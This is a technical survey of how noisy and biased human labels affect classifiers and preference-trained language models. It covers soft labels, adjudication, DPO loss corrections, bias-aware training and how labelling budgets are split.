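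For the forum, this suggests giving the most doubtful of the 500 suspect comments to the best moderator. However, a single accuracy figure can mislead, because a labeller who is mediocre overall may be the only one who reads Welsh. The rule also gives weaker labellers only easy comments, so someone with an unlucky start has little chance to show skill on hard ones. And because each example gets only one label, there is no second label to check whether it went to the wrong person.

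### Mistakes and differences of judgement

Voting, Dawid–Skene and OLAS all assume that every comment has one true label. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that this assumption is reasonable for questions such as whether a photograph contains a bird, but often wrong for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Plank separates errors, such as slips of attention, from human label variation, in which people give different labels that are all plausible. The variation can come from an ambiguous text, an unsure annotator or a difference of opinion. One study Plank cites found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

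Careless errors are hard to tell apart from reasonable disagreement, because a vote of seven to three looks the same in both cases. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical framework that treats labelling as measurement. It separates sources of variation, including item difficulty, annotator bias and momentary noise, and includes a check of whether a single truth shared by all annotators or a separate truth for each fits a task better.

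### Keeping the disagreement

Instead of settling a vote of seven to three, the owner can train on it. A soft label gives each class its share of the votes, here 0.7 and 0.3. If the votes have shares *p*₁ to *p*ₖ and the model predicts probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, the loss is

−(*p*₁ log *q*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ).

With the majority label, a model that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one that gives it 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. With the soft label, the same predictions have losses of 1.39 and 0.61. Training on the majority label therefore pushes the model towards certainty, while training on the soft label moves its probability towards the annotators' split.

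In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10H, a dataset they built by having 2,571 crowdworkers sort 10,000 small photographs into ten classes. Each photograph received about 51 judgements. They trained eight kinds of network on the soft labels and on the original single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary photographs of the same kind, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set with unfamiliar examples, such as gazelles that count as deer. The networks were also much less confident when they were wrong. The accuracy gain is modest but grows as the test photographs become less familiar, so soft labels improve robustness to distribution shift.

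Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found similar results with a smaller network trained on the same votes. Replacing majority votes with soft labels raised accuracy from 85.7% to 86.9% and reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 7.0 to 1.9 percentage points. They also tried drawing one vote at random for each photograph in every epoch, so that a photograph whose votes split seven to three gets the first label in about 70% of epochs. This worked as well as soft labels when all the votes were available. With only 5 to 50 votes per photograph, networks trained this way predicted the full set of votes somewhat better than those trained on soft labels, though each comparison had only five runs.

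Each photograph in CIFAR-10H shows a single object, and people disagree about what it is because the pictures are tiny. Soft labels therefore help even when there is a right answer, but these results cannot show how well soft labels represent differences of opinion.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 judgements of whether one sentence follows from the other. A model's uncertainty correlated more closely with disagreement among people when it was trained on soft labels (0.64) than when it was trained on majority votes (0.49). Label smoothing, which adds the same small amount of uncertainty to every label and requires no extra annotation, did no better than majority votes at any strength, because it contains no information about which pairs are ambiguous.

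This information takes many votes to collect. The model needed about 10 annotators per pair to approximate the overall split of opinion and 20 to 50 to learn which pairs people disagree on. Most language datasets have three to five. If 30% of people would call a comment offensive, three random labellers will all call it harmless 34% of the time, and the soft label will show no disagreement.

### Settling on one answer

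The alternative is adjudication, in which an expert or a discussion settles the disagreement and the dataset records one answer. Kohli's results give some support to recording one answer, since accuracy was 77.8% with soft labels and 76.9% with majority votes, a difference that was not statistically significant. An owner who only wants the most likely answer may gain little from collecting 100 votes per item.

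The case for adjudication is stronger when the answer depends on a rule or fact that most people don't know, because one person who knows it is more useful than any number who don't. Beck and colleagues' reviewers missed 69% of the errors that required knowledge of reporting rules, so soft labels made from their votes would, on average, rate these wrong figures as 69% acceptable. A model trained on those labels would learn the reviewers' misunderstanding and how common it was.

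The need for a decision is a weaker reason to adjudicate, because a model trained on soft labels can still support one. When a moderator must either delete a comment or leave it up, the owner can set the share of people who must object before it is deleted.

These experiments compared soft labels only with a majority vote or with a dataset's original labels, so they provide little evidence against careful adjudication by people who understand the task.

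### Telling ambiguity from carelessness

Whether to adjudicate depends on why annotators disagree, which the size of the disagreement can help indicate. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, study ratings on ordered scales, such as the grammatical correctness of a sentence from 1 to 4. They use the term "boundary error" for a rating that is one level off, such as a 3 rated as a 2, which usually reflects an unclear line between neighbouring levels. A rating that is two or more levels off, such as a 4 rated as a 1, is a "concept error" and suggests that someone has misunderstood what the scale measures.

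A second clue is whether careful people make the same kind of error. Xu and colleagues had two graduate students label 40 items for each of four educational tasks, in batches of 20 and with no time limit. They attribute the errors that remain under these conditions mainly to the task. Applied to the forum, with comments rated from 1 to 4 for offensiveness, the two clues suggest different remedies:

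| | Careful labellers also make this kind of error | Only one labeller makes it |
|---|---|---|
| One level off | The line between levels is unclear, so add examples of borderline comments | A slip or a personal threshold, so compare with that person's other ratings |
| Two or more levels off | The definition is unclear, so rewrite it | Probably carelessness or a misread instruction, so have the person look again |

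The study itself used this scheme on the errors of language models. If careful people make a type of error at a rate *h* and the model makes it at a rate *m*, the part of *m* blamed on the task is

*h* × *m* / (*h* + *m*),

and the rest is the model's own. With *h* = 20% and *m* = 30%, the task accounts for 12 points and the model for 18. The formula is hard to justify. If people and the model both erred 20% of the time, it would blame the task for only half of the model's errors.

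Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5 made fewer errors of its own than the older GPT-3.5, while errors attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. They take this as support for the method, but the formula would produce much of this pattern whatever the real cause of the errors. If *h* is 5% and *m* falls from 20% to 15%, for example, errors attributed to the task fall only from 4.0 to 3.75 percentage points.

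The distinction between small and large errors seems more useful than the formula. On one task, people often missed the adjudicated label but mostly by one level, and 200 more labelled examples improved the model's ratings substantially. On another, people were more accurate but made mainly concept errors, and better prompts hardly helped. Two annotators and four tasks are thin evidence. The method also needs adjudicated labels to measure distance from, so it cannot show that a single right answer exists.

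### Correction without a single right answer

When several labels for a comment are defensible, a reviewer who changes "offensive" to "not offensive" may only be replacing one opinion with another. A label is still wrong if the annotator would withdraw it, for example because they clicked the wrong button or missed a word. The dataset's owner can check for such mistakes by sending the comment back to the same annotator, or by asking a reviewer whether the label is reasonable rather than which label they would choose.

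A set of votes can also be wrong as a whole. If all the labellers are students and most members of the forum are retired, the remedy is to add votes from retired people and keep the existing ones unchanged. Sometimes the question needs correcting. "Is this offensive?" is a matter of opinion and could be replaced with "Does this insult another member?", which a moderator can more nearly answer by checking the rules.

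Treating a minority's judgement as noise can remove it almost completely. Suppose one labeller in ten belongs to a group that a certain comment demeans. If 80% of that group and 10% of everyone else find the comment offensive, 17% of all labellers object, and a majority of five random labellers will call it harmless 96% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model could extend the loss to other comments. Because people in the group often disagree with the consensus, the model would record many false alarms for them and give less weight to their "offensive" labels on every comment. A detector trained on the consensus would then flag their remaining labels as likely errors. If the test labels also came from majority votes, overwriting the flagged labels would look like an improvement.

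A soft label of 0.17 records the share of annotators who objected to a comment, but not who they were. A harmless comment gets the same label if 17% of annotators click the wrong button. To tell the two cases apart, the forum owner needs to know who gave each label, and Plank urges dataset builders to publish individual labels with background information about the annotators where they can do so responsibly. The owner still has to decide whose judgement should count. Some of the disagreement among Sap and colleagues' raters was associated with racist beliefs, and an owner may have good reason not to train a model on that disagreement.

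## Biased oracles and wrong preference labels

Annotators' biases also affect language models, which usually learn in part from people's choices between answers. Suppose the forum owner wants a model to draft better replies. The model writes two replies to each question, a moderator marks the better one, and the model trains on these preference labels.

Many such labels are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite error rates of 19–37% for crowdworkers who compared chatbot answers. Some of these errors are probably reasonable disagreements, but the standard training methods treat every label as evidence of which answer is better.

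### From choices to a trained model

Most methods start from the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1.39 gives the higher-scoring option an 80% chance. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) point out in *BA-DPO* that this makes every choice a noisy but unbiased measurement of the difference in quality.

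An older training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the choices, which can then give any answer a score *r*. The language model then learns to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. If the copy writes an answer with probability π₀, the best possible model writes it with a probability π proportional to π₀ × e^(*r*/β). So *r* equals β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the question.

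DPO, which also trains on pairs built from edits, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The constant cancels, so DPO needs no reward model. Its loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the score of the chosen answer *w* minus that of the rejected answer *l*, and an answer's score is β log(π/π₀). Training multiplies the odds of writing *w* rather than *l* by e^(Δ/β), so when β is small, even a modest preference changes the odds a lot. With β = 0.5, if people prefer *w* 80% of the time, training multiplies those odds by 16.

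### Random flips and shared bias

Suppose a moderator clicks the wrong reply with probability η, whatever the replies contain. As with noisy class labels, this changes a reply's probability of winning from *q* to (1 − 2η)*q* + η. With η = 0.2, a *q* of 0.8 becomes 0.68. The better reply still wins more often for any η below 0.5. The model therefore learns the right order but a weaker preference, with the odds growing by a factor of 4.5 instead of 16.

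More data can make up for randomly flipped preference labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves, for a simple class of models, that flipping labels with probability η raises the upper bound on the error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η). The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so reaching the same bound takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels, the same factor as for noisy labels in two-class classification.

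A bias that annotators share has a different effect. Suppose a member asks about the offside rule. Reply A is short, cautious and correct, while reply B is long, confident and wrong on one point. On quality alone, A leads by 0.5 and would win 62% of the time. If the annotators' bias towards length and a confident tone adds 1.0 to B's score, B leads by 0.5 and A wins only 38% of the time. The table shows the chance that most labels favour A if annotators choose independently.

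| Labels on the pair | No errors | 20% random flips | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 57% | 38% |
| 25 | 89% | 77% | 11% |
| 101 | 99% | 93% | 0.6% |

Few real pairs receive 101 labels, but a large dataset contains many pairs of one long and one short reply. Each adds evidence for the same wrong conclusion, so the model's confidence in it increases as the dataset grows.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

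If the owner knows η, the loss can undo the flips on average. Let *L*(*w*, *l*) be the DPO loss with the label as given, and *L*(*l*, *w*) the loss with the two answers swapped. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use

corrected loss = [(1 − η) × *L*(*w*, *l*) − η × *L*(*l*, *w*)] / (1 − 2η).

If the model scores the better answer in a pair 1 point higher than the other, the ordinary loss is 0.31 with the right label and 1.31 with the flipped one. With η = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Since 80% of labels are right and 20% are flipped, the corrected loss averages 0.31, exactly the ordinary loss without flips.

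An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it. This may stop a model from fitting individual wrong labels too closely, but it weakens the preference a second time. In the example with η = 0.2, it lowers the observed 68% to 61%, further from the true 80%.

In practice nobody knows η exactly. If the owner guesses a rate *c* and people choose the better reply in a share *s* of the labels, the corrected loss teaches the model a preference of

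(*s* − *c*) / (1 − 2*c*).

For the reply that truly wins 80% of the time but appears to win 68%, different guesses have these effects:

| Guessed flip rate | Preference the model learns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 68% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 20% (correct) | 80% |
| 30% | 95% |
| 35% | No limit; training pushes it towards 100% |

Guessing too low a rate leaves some of the damage in place, while guessing too high makes the model overconfident. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on held-out data. But if the held-out labels contain the same errors, cross-validation may select the wrong value.

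Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that they consider safe against high guesses. Apart from a constant, it is

−log[(1 − *c*) × σ(Δ) + *c* × σ(−Δ)].

The expression in brackets is the model's prediction of the label after flips. Wang and colleagues prove that a high guess does no harm, but they assume that the better answer would win every time without flips, which makes it correct to push the preference towards 100%. For an answer that should win 80% of the time, their loss has its minimum at the same values as in the table. The practical advantage of their loss is that a label has almost no effect once the model gives it a very low probability.

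Both corrections assume that every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped, and a shared bias breaks this assumption. In the offside example, A wins 38% of the labels. Correcting for a 20% flip rate lowers this to 30%, which strengthens the wrong preference.

### How much flips cost in practice

Gao and colleagues measured the damage in a controlled experiment. To have correct labels that they could corrupt, they trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, wrote pairs of answers for two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. Three simulated annotators then labelled the pairs:

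- one flipped labels completely at random;
- one erred more often when the two scores were close;
- one judged by scores with random noise added, like a poor reward model.

The researchers set each annotator's error rate at values from 5% to 50%, trained the small model with DPO, and measured its win rate. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the gold reward model scored the trained model's answer above the same model's answer before DPO.

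Below an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The theory suggests a similar acceleration, since the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² rises from about 6 at an error rate of 30% to 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Training still helped at 45%, where the win rate was above one half, but did harm at 50%.

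The three kinds of error did about equal damage at equal rates. But all three were random, because none of the simulated annotators favoured long answers or any other feature unrelated to quality. So the finding that error rate matters more than error type does not extend to systematic errors.

Gao and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model and dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, but neither helped. Removing pairs with similar scores helped against the second and third annotators, even when it removed more than half of the data. It did not help against completely random flips, which are as common among pairs with very different scores as among pairs with similar ones. The filter used the gold model's scores, which a real project would not have, so these gains are probably close to the best case.

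Later experiments with other models and designs support the main finding. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), every method performed worse as the researchers switched more labels. The robust loss the paper introduces did slightly worse than plain DPO at the lower noise level and better at the higher one. A loss designed to tolerate wrong labels can therefore perform slightly worse when most labels are right.

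### Detecting flipped pairs

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, designed a loss, Hölder-DPO, that also identifies suspect labels. Each label's influence is multiplied by an extra factor *p*^γ, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the label. They set γ to 2, so the factor is 0.64 for a label with a probability of 80% and 0.0025 for one with a probability of 5%. Labels to which the model gives a very low probability therefore have almost no influence on training.

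After training, the method estimates what share of the labels are flipped and flags that share, choosing the labels to which the model gives the lowest probability. It needs no labels known to be correct, but it assumes that a good model would give flipped labels a very low probability. This assumption holds for a careless click on a clear pair, but not for a slip between two similar answers or a bias that the model has learned from most of the labels.

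One test used 10,000 pairs of short film-review texts, and a sentiment classifier judged which text in each pair was more positive. When 40% of the labels were flipped, Hölder-DPO estimated that 23.7% were flipped, and 92.9% of the labels it flagged really were wrong, so it found about 55% of the flips. With γ = 6, it would have found about 86% of them, and 83% of the labels it flagged would have been wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues had removed pairs with nearly equal scores, which makes flips easier to detect than in ordinary data.

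Detection of flipped labels was almost perfect on a set of assistant dialogues. But GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in that set and not the rejected ones, so a model could have detected the flips partly from the style of the answers.

The gain in the trained models was smaller. In a test on multilingual chats with 40% of the preference labels flipped, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. A model with 12 billion parameters won 64.7% of these comparisons after Hölder-DPO, 60.2% after plain DPO and 59.9% after training with Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction.

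Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's HH dataset of chatbot comparisons without adding any errors. It estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs improved the results of every training method they tried, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. However, in many of the flagged pairs, both answers complied with a harmful request. Neither answer should be preferred in those pairs, so the 25% is not simply a rate of flipped labels. The AI-checked audit of this dataset's test portion confirmed errors in only about 2% of the pairs, though it may have missed others.

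### Guarding against the worst case

Label errors can also depend on the model. If people keep labelling the model's newest answers and slightly favour wordy ones, the model writes wordier answers, which then make up the next comparisons. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) address this in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*. They assume only that each observed preference probability is within some distance ρ of the ideal one, not that errors are random, and they minimise the loss for the worst case in that range.

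The worst case has a simple form. Swapping the winner and the loser changes the loss by exactly Δ, so moving a preference probability by ρ in the most harmful direction adds ρ × |Δ|. Robust training therefore minimises

ordinary loss + ρ × average of |Δ|.

The penalty discourages any strong preference, because a strong preference costs most if the oracle turns out to be wrong.

Li and colleagues tested this on a very small simulated model that chose among 12 fixed answers to each prompt. When style and redundancy conflicted with quality, the oracle favoured answers with more of them by up to 7.5 percentage points. The last column below follows from the formula, because a model that still matches its frozen copy has Δ = 0 and a loss of log 2 whatever the labels are.

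| | Ordinary training | Robust training | No change from the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with ideal labels | 0.6923 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.6960 | 0.6932 | 0.6931 |
| Average gap between answers (\|Δ\|/β) | 0.4928 | 0.0025 | 0 |

The robust model is much less sensitive to a biased oracle mainly because it is almost identical to a model that has learned nothing. Li and colleagues describe this result as a small loss of fit in exchange for much lower sensitivity to the oracle. Ordinary training also learned very little here, improving the ideal loss by only 0.0008, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not show that the method can produce a useful model. With a smaller ρ, a model would keep more of what it learns, but choosing ρ would require knowing how biased the oracle is.

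### A separate term for bias

Ferrara and colleagues add the annotator's bias to the formula. The owner first names an attribute that should not count, such as length. Annotator *k* has a bias θₖ towards it, and the loss becomes

−log σ(Δ + θₖ × *d*),

where *d* is 1 if only the chosen answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. In the offside example, B's observed lead is 0.5. If θ is 1.0, the model has to learn a lead of −0.5 for B to explain the votes, which puts A ahead again.

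The votes alone cannot determine θ. Suppose that on pairs of otherwise equal quality, Ann favors long replies by 1.5 and Ben by 0.5. Length might add nothing to quality, in which case their biases are 1.5 and 0.5, or it might add 1.0, in which case their biases are 0.5 and −0.5. Both explanations predict the same votes. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine the difference between annotators' biases but not the average. By default, the training procedure attributes the shared preference to bias, so the model keeps roughly its original rate of long replies. The owner can set a target rate instead, but either choice is a decision about what counts as quality.

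In one experiment, the researchers signed chatbot answers with first names that readers associate with women or men and with Black or white people. They planted biases in sixty simulated annotators. At first, the model signed with each kind of name about equally often. The table gives the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Share of signatures | Before training | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
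| Women's names | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Names associated with Black people | 52% | 99% | 61% |

DPO amplified the annotators' bias. When only the name differed, annotators chose the name associated with Black people about 67% of the time, but the trained model used such names in 99% of its signatures. The factor e^(Δ/β) explains how this can happen. With β = 0.2, for example, a two-to-one preference in the votes multiplies the odds by 32. Across two model sizes, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift.

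A second experiment used 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators, who tended to prefer longer answers. DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens. With BA-DPO they were 335 to 341 tokens long, about half the increase. Nobody knows how much of DPO's increase was due to bias, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

A single bias term for all annotators worked as well as one term for each. The trained model isn't given the annotators' identities, so only the bias they share can affect it. Individual terms are useful for finding annotators who need new instructions. In the signature experiment, the estimates had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted biases.

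BA-DPO corrects only the attributes that someone declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two name attributes, the bias towards the other stayed in the model. Correcting for one attribute can also change another. At its published strength, an older method that penalises length cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with formatting marks from 58% to 70%.

### False alarms about danger

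Some oracles give simpler feedback than a comparison. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 move through small grid puzzles with hidden hazards. After each step, a simulated oracle indicated only whether the step was dangerous. The model rewrote its own list of safety rules after every three attempts, three times in total, while its weights stayed fixed.

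Gallego then made the oracle raise false alarms on up to half of the safe steps. Across five puzzles, the average score fell by 15%, but the puzzles differed widely:

| Puzzle | Score with false alarms, relative to a clean oracle |
|---|---|
| Off Switch | 100% at every noise level |
| Whisky & Gold | 100% at every noise level |
| Side Effects | 81% from 10% false alarms upwards |
| Absent Supervisor | 41% from 20% false alarms upwards |
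| Boat Race | −50% at 5% false alarms, then a recovery at higher rates |

Two of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In Whisky & Gold, the model also learned the safe route without any warnings, because the dangerous item lowered its visible reward, so the result shows little about how it copes with a bad oracle. In Absent Supervisor, the 41% is a score of 17 divided by a clean score of 41. But in Gallego's main experiment, the same model with a clean oracle had a median score of 25 in that puzzle, with runs ranging from 17 to 41. The noisy score is 68% of that median and within the range of the clean runs. With only three runs per setting, part of the drop could be chance.

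One of the model's rules was to treat an action as dangerous only if a warning appeared in at least two attempts for the same action in the same place. With 10% false alarms, this rule would wrongly flag a safe step taken in all three attempts only 3% of the time. With 50%, it would do so half the time, so the model must have also relied on something else, perhaps its own guesses about what looks dangerous. The false alarms were also random. If a monitor always misfired on the same square, the rule would not filter out those false alarms. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which could be worse because the model would receive no sign of the hazard.

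### Choosing a remedy

Each remedy for wrong preference labels depends on an assumption about the errors.

| Remedy | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove close pairs | Errors fall mainly on answers of similar quality | Errors are just as common on clear pairs |
| Remove labels that the model finds improbable | Wrong labels contradict what most labels teach | Most annotators share the error |
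| Correct the loss for a flip rate | Every pair has the same, known chance of a flip | The chance depends on the answers |
| Minimise the worst-case loss | The oracle's bias stays below a known limit | The limit is so high that the model learns almost nothing |
| Add a bias term | The bias follows an attribute that someone has named | The bias follows another attribute, or the attribute is part of quality |
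| Have people label the pairs again | The new annotators make fewer errors and do not share the old bias | The new annotators come from the same crowd |

None of these experiments sent suspect pairs back to people, so none directly compares fresh human labels with the automatic remedies. For random flips, human review may not be worth the cost, because a preference label has only two values and a program can correct a suspect label by swapping it. If 93 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, swapping all of them leaves seven errors, whereas a reviewer who errs 20% of the time would leave about 20. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes PerpCorrect, a method that corrects labels automatically using the perplexities of the two answers.

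That calculation holds only if the detector is as precise as the one in the film-review test, which may not be possible on real data. Swapping the labels also doesn't help when both answers are bad, as they are in many of the flagged pairs from Anthropic's dataset. A person can notice this and write a better answer.

Fresh human judgement matters most for shared biases, because the size of such a bias can't be measured from the existing labels. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased. In the offside example, the crowd prefers the long reply 62% of the time, and unbiased judges would prefer it 38% of the time. On 100 such pairs, the judges' figure would have a margin of error of about 10 points, small enough to detect the 24-point gap. The owner would still need to find judges who don't share the crowd's taste for long, confident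 replies, for instance by asking people who know the offside rule to check the replies against it.

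## How far a correction budget reaches

The forum owner can afford fresh judgements from unbiased people on a hundred comments, but perhaps not on a million. Correcting old comments also leaves less money for labelling new ones. If the owner can pay for 1,000 more labels, each can be either a second opinion on an old comment or a first label for a new one.

### One label each or several

Suppose each worker is right 75% of the time on a two-class task. Asking three workers about one comment raises the accuracy of its label to 84%, but the same money would buy one label each for three comments. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, found that which option produces the better classifier depends on how flexible the classifier is, how accurate the workers are, and how large the budget is.

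Flexibility matters, for example, in a program that learns from people's ages who counts as a senior citizen, where the true limit is 65. If the program can only choose a single cut-off age, a few wrong labels barely move it, and labelling more people helps by filling in the ages around 65. If it can divide the ages into any number of groups, it can put each wrongly labelled person in a separate group and so learn the errors. In simulations with 500 labels from workers who were right 75% of the time, simple linear classifiers did best with one label per example, while more flexible ones, such as decision trees, did better with several.

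Extra votes improve a label most when workers are moderately accurate. The table below shows the effect of taking a majority vote of three workers, stopping as soon as two agree. The third column uses the earlier result that a label with probability η of being wrong is worth about (1 − 2η)² clean labels.

| Accuracy of one worker | Accuracy of the majority | Worth compared with a single label | Average votes needed |
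|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 2.2 times | 2.5 |
| 75% | 84% | 1.9 times | 2.4 |
| 90% | 97% | 1.4 times | 2.2 |

By the formula, taking a majority label always uses more votes than the benefit justifies. But the formula applies to a learner that picks the best of a fixed set of rules, and wrong labels can do much more harm to a flexible model that memorises them.

The budget affects whether relabelling beats single labels, because random errors average out as the data grow. With decision trees and workers who were right 75% of the time, relabelling did better at small budgets, but single labels overtook it at about 60,000. With workers who were right 55% of the time, single labels overtook it at about 4,000. With excellent workers, single labels were always better.

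Lin and colleagues also tried a linear classifier on 12 public datasets. With the 55% workers, relabelling did better only on the five datasets with 100 or more features, where even a linear classifier is flexible. They simulated all the workers, giving them equal accuracy and independent errors. They chose the examples at random, so these results do not cover relabelling that concentrates on suspect labels.

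### Relabelling only the suspects

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested targeted relabelling on four language tasks. Each example in their datasets already had several labels from real people, and the program drew its "new" labels from those. They compared these ways of spending 12,000 annotations:

- one label for each of 12,000 examples;
- three labels for each of 4,000 examples, with a majority vote;
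- one label for each of 10,000 examples, then two more for the 1,000 that looked most suspicious to a first model;
- one label for each of 12,000 examples, plus a noise layer, an extra part of the network that learns which classes annotators confuse and that is dropped after training.

The table gives average scores across the trained models. For targeted relabelling, it shows results for the best of four detectors, which ranks examples by loss. The last column comes from a model trained on the datasets' gold labels, which the budget would not cover.

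| Task | One label each | Three labels each | Targeted relabelling | Noise layer | 12,000 gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| Inference between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | – | 30.1 |

Triple labelling came last on every task. Targeted relabelling gained only 0.1 to 0.7 points over single labels, and the noise layer did slightly better on two tasks without any extra annotation. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering. The gains were so small because even gold labels for every example added only 0.5 to 1.5 points (last column).

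It still mattered which examples were relabelled. With one of the models, relabelling 1,000 random examples gave lower scores on all four tasks than no relabelling. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the labels that the loss-based detector flagged were wrong. The best split on that task was 8,000 single labels and 2,000 relabelled examples, which puts a third of the budget into correction.

### Repeat labelling with real crowdworkers

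A more recent study seems to favour repeat labelling. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) had nine or ten crowdworkers label each of 3,000 news items, 3,000 complaints about financial products and 3,000 film plots. Average accuracy was 74% for the news items, 79% for the complaints and 56% for the film plots. They used these answers to compare eight active learning methods, each starting with 500 correct labels and a budget of 100 units for each of ten rounds. An answer cost from 1 unit for the least accurate worker to 10 for the most accurate.

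Two methods that use several workers to label the same text tended to do better than two designed to find the single best worker. On film plots, the best method labelled only about four plots per round and got three right. One of the methods designed to find the best worker labelled about 28 plots, got 13 right, and produced the worst classifier.

Several differences between the studies help to reconcile this with the results of Chen and colleagues. Totakura and colleagues mainly compared repeat labelling with a search for the best worker, who was also expensive. Their closest equivalent to buying more single labels was picking texts and workers at random, and the two relabelling methods did significantly better than this in only three of six comparisons.

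The budgets were also far smaller, with ten rounds adding a few hundred labels at most. Lin and colleagues found relabelling most useful when budgets were small. The model had already learned from 500 correct labels, so a batch of mostly wrong labels could easily make it worse.

Al Forhad and Shi also varied the error rate of their simulated annotator, which was 30% in their main tests. At 50%, their method clearly outperformed the other relabelling methods, but at 10% all the methods performed about equally well.

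The news results are weak evidence in this comparison because accuracy hardly changed over the ten rounds, and one of the best methods there got fewer than three of its ten labels per round right. With the 500 starting labels, the model had apparently already learned most of what it could. Accuracy did rise when Totakura and colleagues started with 50 or 100 labels instead.

Repeat labelling also failed on 89 news items that every worker got wrong. If ten workers with an average accuracy of 74% made independent mistakes, the expected number of such items among 3,000 would be below 0.01. One of the 89 items reports a survey finding that currency traders are pessimistic about the dollar. Nine workers labelled it "Business" and one "Sports", but the official label is "World". "Business" seems at least as reasonable as "World".

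For a training set with a large budget and fairly reliable workers, collecting one label per example and checking the most suspicious ones seems the best choice. With a small budget or very unreliable workers, collecting several labels per example is more attractive. Test sets, by contrast, need accurate labels even if that means fewer examples. Where several votes are necessary, a stopping rule can reduce the cost. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a policy for deciding, before each planned vote, whether to collect it. The policy cut annotation costs by 35% and kept more than 99.9% of the majority-vote labels.

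### Cheap labels and good labels

The owner may also be able to choose between many cheap labels and a few good ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) set fictitious prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a cheap one. The cheap labels came from a small language model, not from people. A larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on the cheap labels first and then on the good ones.

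On average over five tasks, buying only cheap labels worked best for budgets up to $64, because 64 good labels were too few to train on. A mix of the two worked best at $256 to $512, and buying only good labels worked best from $1,024.

In separate results for three of the tasks, the best share of cheap labels was still 30% with a budget of $1,025. That is a share of the number of labels, and at a tenth of the price they would use only about 4% of the money, so the contradiction is smaller than it seems. With a budget of $257, the best share was 90% of the labels, or roughly half the money.

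Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a set of exam questions, 1,024 good labels were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter model, while 256 were enough to bring out most of the 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, did well with only 16. Good labels therefore seem to become the better purchase earlier as models grow. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI may have prepared GPT-4o-mini for such questions. These tasks also test knowledge that large models already have, and a model may need many more labels to learn what counts as an insult on a particular forum.

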